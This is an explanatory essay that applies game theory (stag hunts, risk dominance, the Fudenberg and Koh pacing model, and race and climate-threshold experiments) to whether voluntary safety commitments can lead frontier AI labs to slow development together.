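# Equilibrium selection devices in voluntary AI safety commitments

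## What is an equilibrium selection device, and why might AI labs need one?

Voluntary AI safety commitments are promises that companies make about how they will build, test or release AI models. No law requires companies to make or keep them. A company might promise to let outsiders test a model before release, or to hold back a model that fails a safety test. These precautions take time and money, so a company may be willing to take them only if its competitors do too. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is useful for studying this situation and whether promises without legal force can get all the companies to be careful together.

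In the summer of 2026 several leaders of the frontier labs, the companies that build the most capable AI models, described their industry in these terms. In June Marina Favaro and Jack Clark wrote in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development. They added that a pause by one lab alone "accomplishes much less", because it would mainly change who is in front. In July Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, wrote in *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age* that the field was "locked" in a commercial and geopolitical race that was moving faster than anyone's understanding of the technology.

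In the same month, 1,386 employees of frontier companies signed a joint statement, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signers included Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. They wrote that every company and country was under intense competitive pressure "not to unilaterally slow". Pacing means slowing the growth of AI capabilities so that safety work can keep up, without stopping development. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told reporters that pacing was in everyone's interest and that he had discussed the need for it with White House officials (Axios, *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*).

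The CBS News headline *Workers at leading AI companies call for a slowdown in AI development* slightly overstated what the signers asked for. They wanted the US government to support an international effort to build the tools that would make a slowdown possible, but they did not call for the slowdown itself. In September, the four biggest labs went further and endorsed a slower pace outright, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*.

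If every lab would prefer a slower race but none will slow alone, each needs to be persuaded that the others will slow too. Labs and governments have four main ways to try. A lab can make a public commitment to do something whatever the others decide. It can also make a conditional pledge to act if named others do. Anthropic came close to this in June, when it wrote that it expected to slow or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did so. Labs can also join a standards body, an organisation that writes common rules and checks who meets them. Hassabis proposed one modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded organisation that polices Wall Street under government oversight, and wanted it to be able to coordinate a slowdown if the danger grew. Amodei, Altman and Hassabis all favour outside testing and some standard-setting body, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026).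 A government can also call the labs to a meeting, where each lab hears the others' promises and sees them hear its own.

Voluntary and compulsory measures are harder to separate than the definition suggests. In June 2026 an export-control order froze Anthropic's most powerful models overnight, and the company spent two and a half weeks negotiating their release. OpenAI, hoping to escape the same treatment, then agreed to launch its GPT-5.6 model only to partners the government had vetted, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). That step was voluntary only in form. Under Hassabis's proposed standards body, labs would submit models voluntarily at first but would later need a pass to sell in the United States.

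In game theory, an equilibrium selection device is anything that leads players to expect one equilibrium over another without changing the game's payoffs. A pure promise between AI labs works this way because it changes only what the labs expect of one another. A threat, by contrast, lowers the payoff from carelessness. Real devices often change both expectations and payoffs.

### A game with two equilibria

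The usual model for this kind of problem is the stag hunt. *The Stag Hunt* (Skyrms, 2001) traces the game to a few lines of Rousseau. Hunters who want a deer must each stay at their post, but a hunter who sees a hare within reach will run after it without scruple. Skyrms points out that Rousseau left much open, including how much a hare and a share of the deer are worth. Anyone who applies the story has to supply these values.

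Suppose two AI labs each choose between developing carefully and racing. Each cell below gives Lab A's payoff first and Lab B's second.

| | Lab B is careful | Lab B races |
|---|---|---|
| **Lab A is careful** | 9, 9 | 2, 8 |
| **Lab A races** | 8, 2 | 5, 5 |

The numbers are invented, and each one combines everything a lab's leaders care about, from profit to avoiding a catastrophe. If both labs are careful, both stay in business and the technology arrives more safely, so each gets 9. A lab that races against a careful rival takes the lead but faces a danger it created, so it gets 8. If both labs race, they split the market and face a larger danger together, so each gets 5.

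A lab that is careful while its rival races gets the lowest payoff, 2, because it gives up its lead and the danger remains. In *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, a commentary for the Council on Foreign Relations, Martin describes one commercial source of that loss. Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public at valuations above a trillion dollars, and the likely market reaction strongly discouraged slowing down.

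An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no player gains by changing its own choice alone. Joint care is an equilibrium because a lab that switches to racing drops from 9 to 8. Joint racing is also an equilibrium because a lab that switches to being careful drops from 5 to 2. The outcomes where one lab races and the other is careful are not equilibria, because the careful lab would rather race (5 beats 2) and the racing lab would rather be careful (9 beats 8). This is therefore a coordination game, with two equilibria in which each lab makes a definite choice, and each lab's best move depends on what the other does.

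A "keep left" road sign is an everyday example of an equilibrium selection device in the strict sense. Either side of the road works as long as everyone drives on the same one, and drivers would follow the sign even without a fine because nobody wants to be the only one on the right. For both labs, however, one equilibrium is worth nearly twice as much as the other, so it may seem odd that they would need a selection device.

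### How sure a lab has to be

They need one because of the 2. Let p be the probability, in Lab A's eyes, that Lab B will be careful. Lab A can then work out what to expect from each choice:

- Care brings 9p + 2(1 − p), which is 2 + 7p.
- Racing brings 8p + 5(1 − p), which is 5 + 3p.

Being careful is the better choice only if 2 + 7p is greater than 5 + 3p, which means that p, the probability that the rival is careful, must be above 3/4. A lab that thinks there is a 60% chance its rival will be careful still does better by racing (6.8 against 6.2). At 80%, it does better by being careful (7.6 against 7.4).

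A promise can raise a rival's confidence from 40% to 60% without changing anyone's behaviour, while a smaller increase from 70% to 80% crosses the threshold and changes what labs do. An observer who judges a commitment by whether the other labs responded will therefore miss progress that stops short of the threshold. Confidence can also fall below the threshold, so a rumour that a rival is cutting corners can tip a careful lab into racing even if the rumour is false.

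In *A general theory of equilibrium selection in games. Chapter 5*, Harsanyi and Selten (1984) were developing a theory that would pick out a single equilibrium in every game. It draws on two concepts that describe this conflict. The payoff-dominant equilibrium, here joint care, gives every player more than any other equilibrium does. In a symmetric two-player game like this one, the risk-dominant equilibrium is the one whose action is best for a player who thinks the other is equally likely to take either action. At p = 1/2, the expected payoff is 5.5 for care and 6.5 for racing, so joint racing is risk-dominant.

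Harsanyi and Selten's general test gives the same result. For each equilibrium, it multiplies together the losses each player would suffer by deviating alone. Each lab would lose 1 by deviating from joint care, for a product of 1, and 3 by deviating from joint racing, for a product of 9. The equilibrium with the larger product is risk-dominant, which here is joint racing.

Harsanyi and Selten first held that rational players in a stag hunt would choose the payoff-dominant equilibrium, but in 1995 Harsanyi adopted risk dominance as the criterion instead. Models of large populations mostly support his later view. If players adjust to what others are doing and occasionally make mistakes, then as mistakes become rarer the population ends up almost always at the risk-dominant equilibrium, even when everyone would be better off at the payoff-dominant one. The result depends on how people learn,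 though, and players who copy whoever is doing best can settle on the better outcome. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality Provides a Solution to Social Dilemmas* (2025) describes a population in a stag hunt as bistable, meaning that it can settle in either state, including the inferior one.

Laboratory subjects do not reliably follow either criterion. In the experiment behind *Why Do Experimental Subjects Choose an Equilibrium*, people played a two-by-two coordination game in which a single equilibrium was both payoff-dominant and risk-dominant, yet only half of them chose the matching strategy. The directors of a handful of AI companies differ from these anonymous subjects because they have advisers and have known one another for years. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that p will be close to 1 merely because the better outcome is obvious to everyone.

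### Why it helps to say it in public

Lab A's estimate of p depends on how sure Lab B is that Lab A will be careful, because Lab B is running the same calculation and will be careful only if it is more than 75% sure of Lab A. Lab B's confidence depends in turn on how sure it thinks Lab A is of Lab B, and so on. Even if both labs want joint care and each believes the other wants it too, they might still race because neither knows what the other believes.

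Common knowledge stops the regress. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, knows that the others know it, and so on without end. A private letter from one lab to another falls short of this because the sender cannot be certain that the recipient read it, or that the recipient knows the sender is certain. A public announcement that all the labs witness together comes much closer. Focal points, Thomas Schelling's term for outcomes that players expect each other to choose because they stand out, also come much closer.

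At least one signer of *Pacing the Frontier* had this in mind. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, said he signed because the statement "helps establish common knowledge about the possible need for coordination mechanisms". The signers made it common knowledge that many senior people at rival labs see joint restraint as valuable. They did not promise that any lab would be careful, and those who added comments did so in a personal capacity. In terms of the table, the labs learned more from the statement about each other's 9 than about each other's p. This is still useful, because a lab that doubts whether its rival values joint care at all has no reason to trust it.

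### Five labs

There are more than two frontier AI labs. Suppose there are five, and that one lab racing is enough to spoil the result for everybody, as it might be if the danger comes from whichever system is least safe. A careful lab gets a payoff of 9 if the other four are all careful and 2 otherwise. A racing lab gets 8 if the other four are all careful and 5 otherwise. Game theorists call this a weakest-link game, a coordination game in which everyone's result depends on the least careful player.

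With five labs, it is still an equilibrium for all of them to be careful, and also for all of them to race. The calculation is the same as before, except that p is now the probability that all four other labs are careful, and it still has to exceed 3/4. If the four act independently and each is careful with probability q, then p = q⁴, so q has to be above the fourth root of 3/4, or about 0.93. A lab that is 90% sure each rival will be careful should race, because the chance that all four will be careful is only about 66%. With ten labs, q has to be above about 0.97.

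This result depends heavily on the labs choosing independently. If the other four labs respond to the same event, so that they either all become careful or all keep racing, the chance that all four are careful is the same as the chance that any given one is, and 75% is enough again. If each of the four is 80% likely to keep its promise, the chance that all four do is 41% when they decide independently and 80% when they all keep or break their promises together. This favors devices that involve all the labs at once, such as a standards body or a meeting, provided the labs really do act together. If a lab signs at the meeting and cheats afterwards, the others face independent risks again.

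Theory also becomes less decisive as the group grows. In games where each player chooses between a safe option and a risky one whose payoff rises as more players choose it, the leading theories of equilibrium selection pick the same equilibrium when there are two players, but generally pick different ones when there are more.

### When racing alone pays best

All of this assumes that a lab would rather be careful alongside a careful rival than take advantage of it. If the payoff for racing alone were 10 instead of 8, care would still bring 2 + 7p, but racing would bring 10p + 5(1 − p), or 5 + 5p. Care would then be better only if 2p exceeded 3, which is impossible because p cannot exceed 1. Even a lab certain of its rival's care would get 10 by racing and 9 by being careful. Joint racing would be the only equilibrium, and both labs would get 5 when they could have had 9. The game would be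 a prisoner's dilemma, in which each player gains by defecting whatever the others do.

That game has only one equilibrium when it is played once, so an equilibrium selection device has nothing to select. The public promises and meetings described above work by raising p, but even raising p to 1 wouldn't change a lab's best choice here. A device could help only by changing the payoffs, for instance if an inspector could expose a lab that raced in secret, or if a standards body could keep that lab's models off the market.

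The stag hunt turns into the prisoner's dilemma gradually as the payoff from racing alone rises. If that payoff is t and the other three payoffs stay fixed, a lab can expect to do better by being careful only if the probability that the other lab will be careful is above 3/(12 − t). This threshold is 50% at t = 6, above which racing is risk-dominant, and it rises to 60% at 7, 75% at 8, about 86% at 8.5 and 100% at 9. *The Evolution of Altruistic Rationality* shows the same transition with different numbers, holding the reward for joint cooperation at 3 and raising the temptation to defect until, at 3, the stag hunt becomes a prisoner's dilemma. A device that lowers the payoff from racing alone can therefore be useful well before it removes the temptation altogether, because labs need less trust in each other for being careful to be the better choice.

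The labs may have different payoffs, and one lab's stronger incentive to race can be enough to make both race. If Lab B's payoff for racing alone is 10 while Lab A's is 8, Lab B will race regardless of what Lab A does, Lab A will expect this, and both will race. Suspicion can have the same effect. If Lab A thinks there is more than a one-in-four chance that Lab B's payoff is 10, its p falls below 3/4 and it races, even if Lab B's payoff is actually 8 and Lab B would have been careful.

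Repeated play can restore a choice between equilibria. Suppose two labs with the prisoner's dilemma payoffs meet repeatedly, each can see what the other did, and each follows the rule "be careful until the other races, then always race". A lab that breaks the rule by racing gains 1 in that round and loses 4 in every later round, so joint care is an equilibrium again as long as the labs value each round at least a fifth as much as the one before. Joint racing remains an equilibrium too, so the labs again need a selection device. These conditions are demanding for AI, though. Favaro and Clark think training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and a lab that pulls far enough ahead may not expect a next round.

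*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) models an AI race in which the players' incentives depend on the time span considered. In each round, unsafe play earns more than safe play whatever the rival does, and two unsafe players earn more (2 each) than two safe ones (1 each). A lab that looked only at its next release would therefore see no reason for restraint. Over the whole race, however, unsafe players build up a risk of losing everything. Two players who are always safe finish with 59 each, while two who are never safe finish with an average of 68 multiplied by their chance of escaping that loss. Joint safety therefore has the higher expected payoff once the risk is above about 13%.

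Axios and Martin both described the labs' predicament in 2026 as a prisoner's dilemma, but Martin's own account fits the first table better. He wrote that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI wanted to slow down without "some assurance" that the other would not exploit it, and assurance helps only a lab that would respond to it by being careful. *Algorithmic bottlenecks in evolution* (2026) makes the same distinction, saying that a stag hunt calls for trust and assurance, while in a prisoner's dilemma each player has an incentive to defect whatever the other does.

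Anthropic's June text contains evidence for both readings. The company expects that it would slow down if others verifiably did, which fits a payoff of 8 for continuing while the others pause. But the next paragraph fits a payoff of 10, because Favaro and Clark call the incentive to defect quietly "enormous" and say that a lab that continued while the others paused could take the lead.

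## Is there a safe equilibrium for AI labs to reach?

Promises and meetings can bring AI labs to joint care only if joint care is an equilibrium. The payoff table above assumes that it is, but nobody has measured the labs' real payoffs. Economists can model how speed, profit and danger depend on one another, and then work out which outcomes would last. Their early models offered little hope, but in a model from September 2026, a safe equilibrium exists if the danger is high enough. Over a wide range of danger, a reckless equilibrium exists as well.

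### Two early models

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and some maximum μ, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works with a probability equal to the winner's safety level and otherwise causes a disaster. Teams also feel some enmity towards each other, from 0 for a team that does not mind who wins to 1 for a team that finds a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

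If no team knows its own capability or anyone else's, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), where e is the enmity and n is the number of teams, or full safety if that fraction is above 1. With full enmity and μ = 1, two teams run a 50% risk of disaster and five teams run an 80% risk. The risk rises when teams know more about capabilities, because a leader who knows a rival is close behind reduces safety to stay ahead. With two teams, full enmity and μ = 2, the risk is zero if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if both know both.

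Armstrong and colleagues found only one equilibrium in each of these cases, so a selection device would have nothing to select. Most of their remedies change the game by merging teams, reducing the enmity between them, or favouring research in which skill counts for more than risk-taking. They also suggest agreements that would let teams move away from the equilibrium, but these would need enforcement because each team would gain by breaking them. The model rules out a milder solution because each team chooses its safety level once and cannot respond to the others' choices.

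Six years later, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019), written at OpenAI, treated careful development as a collective action problem, in which companies would all prefer more caution but competition pushes each to hurry. It listed five factors that make cooperation more likely, and each corresponds to something in the two-lab payoff table. High trust is a high p. A shared upside is a large payoff for joint care (the 9), and a shared downside is a small payoff for joint racing (the 5). Low exposure means a lab loses little by being careful alone (the 2), and low advantage means it gains little by racing alone (the 8).

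Askell and colleagues did not solve a game, so they give the direction of each factor's effect but not whether the effect is large enough. They also acknowledge that their analysis assumes an advantage to being first, and they point out that companies that enter a market late often do better because they can learn from the front-runner's research and face clearer regulation. If that holds for AI, the payoff from racing while other labs are careful is lower than most people suppose, and a lab needs less trust in the others to be careful itself.

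### A race with a safety line

The model closest to the labs' situation is in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), which analyzes when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without a government making them do it.

Each firm chooses a development speed at every moment, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing). Its capability is the total of its past speeds. A safety line, which stands for the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, moves forward at a constant speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while the more capable firm is at or below the line. Once that firm is above it, a disaster can strike at any time, at a rate that stays the same or rises as the gap widens. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits.

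A firm's profit rises at a rate α with its own progress and falls at a smaller rate β with its rival's. Two firms that advance side by side therefore both earn more over time, and when they race, each firm's profit grows at a rate α − β. Each firm discounts future profits at a rate r.

Fudenberg and Koh compare two strategy profiles. In the racing profile, both firms always run at full speed. In the pacing profile, firms that are level move along the safety line at speed g. If one firm is ahead, the other races to catch up while the leader decides how soon to stop and wait. A leading lab therefore has to give up its lead to reach the safe outcome.

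### When pacing pays better than racing

We first consider which outcome the firms would choose together, before asking which outcomes are equilibria. Suppose both firms are exactly at the safety line, and that above the line disaster occurs at a constant yearly rate λ.

- If both pace, their profits grow at g(α − β) a year. All their future profits are then worth 1/(r − g(α − β)) times their current annual profit.
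- If both race, their profits grow faster, at α − β, but a disaster may end them. Their future profits are worth 1/(r − (α − β) + λ) times their current annual profit.

Joint pacing is worth at least as much as joint racing when λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β), meaning that the yearly danger is at least as large as the yearly profit growth the firms give up by pacing. If safety work advances at half the speed of a racing lab (g = 0.5) and joint racing raises profits by 10% a year (α − β = 0.10), the danger has to be at least 0.05 a year.

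In practice, the danger would probably grow as the labs moved further past the line. Fudenberg and Koh account for this by defining an effective hazard, the constant yearly rate of disaster that would give a race from the safety line the same value as the changing rate does. The condition above then holds with the effective hazard in place of λ.

A hazard of 0.05 a year means a 39% chance of disaster within ten years. Firms that look only at profits would be indifferent between taking that risk and following a safe, slower path, because the model counts a disaster only as lost income for the two firms. The economists note that firms that also cared about the harm to everyone else would choose the slower path at lower levels of danger.

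### The three regions

An outcome that both firms prefer is not necessarily one that each would stick to. To see which outcomes last, Fudenberg and Koh look for Markov perfect equilibria, in which each firm's choice depends only on the current state (both capabilities and the position of the safety line) and neither firm could do better by changing its plan from any state. There are two cut-offs for the effective hazard:

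- Below (1 − g)(α − β), racing is an equilibrium and permanent joint pacing is not.
- From (1 − g)(α − β) to (1 − g)α, racing and pacing are both equilibria.
- Above (1 − g)α, pacing is an equilibrium and the racing profile is not.

The lower cut-off is the same as the condition for joint pacing to be worth more than a joint race. A firm that races forever from a tie sets the frontier by itself, so it faces the same danger as in a joint race. Its rival can never be ahead of it, so it also earns at least as much. Each firm can therefore guarantee itself the value of a joint race, and if that is higher than the value of pacing, no promise from the rival will keep the firm on the safety line.

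The upper cut-off arises differently, from the choice facing a firm that is slightly ahead, on the safety line, while its rival always races. Slowing to speed g costs the leader (1 − g)α a year in profit growth and removes the danger for as long as its lead lasts. Once the danger outweighs that cost, the leader does better by slowing for a while, even though the rival will never slow in return, so always racing is no longer its best plan.

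The table below shows the results for α = 0.30, β = 0.20, g = 0.5 and r = 0.15, assuming the danger above the line is constant. The cut-offs are then 0.05 and 0.15. Values are multiples of a firm's current annual profit.

| Yearly hazard above the line | Value of joint pacing | Value of joint racing | Equilibria |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.03 | 10 | 12.5 | Racing |
| 0.06 | 10 | 9.1 | Racing and pacing |
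| 0.10 | 10 | 6.7 | Racing and pacing |
| 0.20 | 10 | 4 | Pacing |

A selection device in the strict sense can work in the two middle rows. At a hazard of 0.10, both firms would be 50% better off pacing, but neither can get there alone, as one of the economists' examples shows. A firm with a small lead, standing on the safety line, considers slowing down until its rival draws level. If the rival is following the pacing profile, the two then pace together permanently. If the rival always races, the firm gives up its lead for only a brief safe interval. Slowing down is then worth 0.3396 and racing at once is worth 0.3448, so the firm races. Whether slowing down is the better choice depends entirely on what the rival will do afterwards.

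The distance between the cut-offs is (1 − g)β, so the more a lab suffers from its rival's progress, the wider the range of danger in which both equilibria exist. If β were zero, the two cut-offs would meet and there would be almost no coordination problem, because the labs would race below the cut-off and pace above it. Rivalry alone therefore does not rule out a safe equilibrium, but it allows the racing equilibrium to persist at levels of danger where both labs would rather pace.

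### What moves the boundaries

Fudenberg and Koh prove that faster safety progress, greater danger and more patient firms all favour pacing. Faster safety progress has the clearest practical meaning. If g rises from 0.5 to 0.8 in the example, the cut-offs fall from 0.05 and 0.15 to 0.02 and 0.06, so a hazard of 0.10, which used to allow both equilibria, now allows pacing but not racing. Funding safety research can therefore change the game itself, whereas a promise could only change expectations. But it may not be enough by itself. If the danger starts at zero on the line and rises in proportion to the distance above it, racing remains an equilibrium for some levels of danger even when safety work advances almost as fast as the labs can.

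Whether a safe equilibrium exists also depends on where the firms start. Capabilities already above the line remain dangerous during a pause, and the firms do not grow while they wait. With the numbers in the table and a hazard of 0.10, two evenly matched firms prefer to wait for safety work to catch up if that takes less than about 3.2 years, and prefer to race if it takes longer. Labs that put off slowing down can therefore lose the safe equilibrium altogether, and a meeting that would have worked one year may fail a few years later with the same participants.

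Pacing is also not always the most profitable equilibrium for the firms. If they can condition their behaviour on past events, they can sometimes take turns, each allowing the other a period of risky development above the line. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when r + λ is below α and the hazard is in the middle region, some equilibrium of this kind gives both firms a strictly higher payoff than pacing. The example with a hazard of 0.10 meets that condition (0.25 against 0.30). Two labs negotiating purely for their own benefit might therefore choose an equilibrium that is better for them but more dangerous for everyone else.

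### Models that nobody outside can see

So far, each firm could always see the other's capability. Real labs use their newest models internally before releasing them, so rivals learn about them late. Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between when a firm develops a capability and when it deploys it, and the rival sees the capability only at deployment.

The detection lag makes cheating more attractive. A firm that is supposed to move at speed g can race in secret, and its rival will not notice until the lag is over. By then the cheating firm's lead equals the lag multiplied by 1 − g. The rival can respond by racing, but it cannot catch up because it cannot go faster than full speed. The cheating firm keeps its extra profits until a disaster occurs.

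In the middle region, labs can sustain pacing only if the lag is short enough. With the numbers above, the longest workable lag is about one year at a hazard of 0.06 and about five years and nine months at 0.10. At exactly 0.05, any lag makes pacing unsustainable. Labs that see only a modest advantage in pacing therefore need transparency most. An embedded evaluator, an outside assessor with employee-like access to a lab, could shorten the lag by reporting on models before release. In this version of the game, which uses a looser definition of equilibrium, joint racing is an equilibrium at every level of danger, because a firm that slows while its equally advanced rival keeps racing loses profit and makes nobody safer.

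Fudenberg and Koh had reached a similar conclusion in a different way two months earlier. *Racing to Ruin* (2026) studies firms that can stop permanently and that monitor each other's progress imperfectly. If the monitoring is very noisy, a firm learns that its rival has stopped too late to respond, and there are equilibria in which neither firm ever stops and disaster is certain. If the monitoring is precise enough, every equilibrium ends in a stop, although each firm would prefer to stop second.

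This seems to contradict *Racing to the Precipice*, where information raised the risk. Teams in that model choose their safety level once, so they can use knowledge of a rival's capability only to decide how much safety to give up. Firms that can keep adjusting their speed can use the same knowledge to check that a rival is still holding back, and to respond if it is not. The labs in 2026 were more like these firms, since they released new models every few months and could change their plans between releases. Transparency probably helps them on balance, but publishing capability scores without an agreement may still raise the risk, as Armstrong and colleagues feared.

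### What people do in a simulated race

Models of profit-maximising firms leave out emotions such as panic and resentment. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* tested how people behave, recruiting 471 participants online, of whom 340 finished. Each played a company in a race against one other person. In every round, both players chose between safe development, which moved them one step forward, and unsafe development, which moved them one and a half. The race lasted at least five rounds, and after that each round had a 20% chance of being the last. The player ahead at the end won 100 points, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

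Only a player who won or tied could suffer a setback, which meant losing everything. The probability of a setback rose with the share of rounds in which that player had been unsafe, up to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. One player's setback never affected the other, unlike the disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

If players could choose only between being always safe and being always unsafe, the number of equilibria would depend on this maximum risk. Against a rival who is always safe, a player earns the 59 points mentioned earlier by being safe, or 121.6 points multiplied by the chance of escaping the setback by being unsafe. Joint safety is therefore an equilibrium when the maximum risk is at least 0.515. Against a rival who is always unsafe, a player earns 68 points multiplied by the same chance by being unsafe, or 5.4 points by being safe and losing the race.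 Joint unsafe play is therefore an equilibrium when the maximum risk is at most 0.921. Both are equilibria between 0.515 and 0.921, a range that includes the 60% and 90% groups.

The two groups should still have behaved very differently. At a maximum risk of 60%, a player choosing between the two plans needs to be about 68% sure that the rival will always play safe before safety becomes the better bet, but at 90%, being 3% sure is enough. Yet after the first round, participants chose the unsafe option 56% of the time in both groups, and 64% of the time in the 10% group, which the researchers added later. The researchers had preregistered a prediction that the 90% group would play more safely than the 60% group, but the data did not support it. Participants' general appetite for risk, measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, did not predict their choices either.

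The rival's previous move was a better predictor of unsafe play. In one of the main analyses, which was exploratory, the odds that a participant chose the unsafe option were more than twice as high if the opponent had done so in the previous round. In the preregistered model, the same association narrowly missed significance. The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker still. Falling behind was associated with more unsafe play in some versions of the analysis, but the association was not always significant, and in the simplest version it was slightly negative.

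The two equilibria also disappear once players can react to each other. Suppose a player is unsafe in the first round and then copies the opponent. Against someone who is always safe, this player finishes half a step ahead and takes the whole prize at very little risk, so always being safe is never an equilibrium when such strategies are available. The researchers compared four strategies, two fixed and two that copied the opponent. When the maximum risk was 10% or 60%, the equilibrium was to be unsafe in every round. At 90%, it was to start safe and then copy the opponent, so two players using this strategy are safe in every round.

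The range from 0.515 to 0.921 is thus fragile evidence that AI labs have a safe equilibrium. Much depends on how the reward varies with the size of a lab's lead. When the winner takes everything, a small lead is worth as much as a large one, so a single unsafe round can be profitable. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, profits rise gradually with capability, so a small lead earns a small reward. Whether real labs can sustain a safe equilibrium may depend on how close AI comes to a winner-take-all market.

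### A danger line that nobody can locate

Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model always know where the safety line is, but AI labs do not, and experiments on climate negotiations suggest that this could matter more than anything else in the model. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty* (Barrett and Dannenberg, 2012), groups contributed money to avoid a catastrophe. They usually succeeded when they knew how much they needed to contribute, and mostly failed when the amount was uncertain. Uncertainty about the severity of the catastrophe did not have this effect.

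Two years later, the same researchers looked for the point at which cooperation breaks down. In *On the Sensitivity of Collective Action to Uncertainty about Climate Tipping Points*, Barrett and Dannenberg (2014) put 500 students into groups of ten. Each student could buy up to ten poker chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each, and every chip paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group bought fewer chips than a threshold number, every member lost €15. The threshold was 150 chips on average. Some groups knew the exact number, while others knew only a range in which every value was equally likely. Before buying, the students proposed a target and announced how much they would contribute, knowing that these pledges were not binding.

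| Threshold (chips) | Groups certain to avoid catastrophe | Players who gave at least what they had pledged |
|---|---|---|
| 150 | 8 of 10 | 98% |
| 145 to 155 | 4 of 10 | 80% |
| 140 to 160 | 0 of 10 | 55% |
| 135 to 165 | 0 of 10 | 46% |
| 100 to 200 | 0 of 10 | 18% |

Simple arithmetic explains the collapse between the second and third rows. Suppose everyone else does their share and one student considers holding back a single expensive chip. This saves €0.95, because the chip costs €1 and pays back €0.05. If the range is 10 chips wide, the missing chip raises the risk of catastrophe by ten percentage points, which costs the student €1.50 on average, so the student buys the chip. If the range is 20 chips wide, the risk rises by only five points, which costs €0.75, so the student keeps the money. The break-even width is 15.8 chips.

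When the range is narrower than that, the game is a coordination game, with a safe equilibrium and another in which nobody contributes. When it is wider, the game is a prisoner's dilemma, and the only equilibrium is the one without contributions. The group would still gain by cooperating, because the missing chip costs its ten members €7.50 in total, but no single member gains by contributing it. Students made the same kind of non-binding promise in every group. They mostly kept it when doing so was in their interest and mostly broke it when the range was widest. This is some of the most direct evidence available that voluntary promises need a safe equilibrium to hold.

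If labs know only that the danger begins somewhere within a wide range of capabilities, each new model adds only a little to the total risk, and its developer can reasonably think it will probably be fine. The labs would then be in the position of the students in the bottom row. The comparison has limits, however, because the outcome of the climate game depended on what ten people contributed in total, so one person's lapse was a small part of it. In an AI race the danger depends on the most capable system, so if every other lab is holding back, a lab that presses ahead causes the whole increase in risk and stands to lose its own business. Fudenberg and Koh also find two equilibria when the danger rises smoothly from zero, as long as it rises steeply enough, although the firms in their model still know where the rise begins.

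One response is to narrow the range. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) tested this with 40 groups of six people who contributed over ten rounds. Some groups knew the threshold was $120, and others knew only that it was between $0 and $240. Halfway through, some of the uncertain groups received a warning that narrowed the range to either $84–$156 or $108–$132.

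The wide warning did not significantly raise contributions. The narrow one raised them to about the level of the groups that had known the amount from the start. If the threshold had turned out to be $120, 70% of the groups with the narrow warning would have avoided catastrophe, against 30% of those with no warning and 90% of those that had known the amount. With only ten groups of each kind, the difference between 70% and 30% was not statistically significant. Only 20% of the groups with the narrow warning reached $132, which would have guaranteed their safety and required just $22 from each member. Better measurement of AI danger could therefore help, but it would have to be quite precise, and people who have it may still contribute slightly too little to be safe.

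Labs could also agree on a line of their own, set well short of where the danger might begin. The weakness is that crossing this line may do no harm, so other labs would have to punish any lab that crossed it. Barrett and Dannenberg draw a similar conclusion for climate policy, and cite the trade restrictions in the Montreal Protocol, the treaty that protected the ozone layer, as an example of enforcement that works when the threat of catastrophe does not. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the rival punishes a lab by going back to racing. This can deter a lab from crossing the agreed line even if nobody knows where the danger begins, provided that the labs can see the line being crossed and expect racing to be worse for them than pacing.

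### Labs that disagree about the danger

That proviso leads to a serious objection. Fudenberg and Koh's two firms face the same hazard and agree on its size, but the people who run AI labs disagree about how dangerous AI is, so they may in effect be playing different games.

In the earlier example, suppose Lab A believes the hazard is 0.10 a year and Lab B believes it is 0.03. Lab A sees two equilibria and much prefers the one in which both labs pace. Lab B expects joint racing to be worth 12.5 years of profit and joint pacing 10, so it races whatever Lab A promises. Lab A then races too, just as it did when Lab B's payoff for racing alone was 10. Fudenberg and Koh state that when firms' profits differ and the hazard never exceeds the upper cut-off, permanent joint pacing can last if and only if each firm, not just the average firm, values it at least as much as joint racing.

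Labs need only agree that the danger is above the lower cut-off, not on how large it is. A lab that puts the hazard at 0.06 and one that puts it at 0.60 would both rather pace. Their disagreement matters only if the cut-off falls between the two estimates, and the cut-off can move. Lab B, at 0.03, would prefer pacing without changing its estimate if safety work advanced at more than 0.7 of racing speed instead of 0.5, because the labs could then pace at a higher speed and Lab B would give up less by joining in. A lab whose leaders care about harm to the public as well as lost profit would also accept pacing at a lower estimate than the table implies.

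The 2012 climate experiment offers some further support, because groups still cooperated when they were uncertain how bad the catastrophe would be. Labs may also be able to cooperate despite different views of how much damage AI could do, if they roughly agree on the point at which it becomes dangerous. But the participants all had the same information, and people who are unsure together may find it easier to cooperate than people who are each sure of something different.

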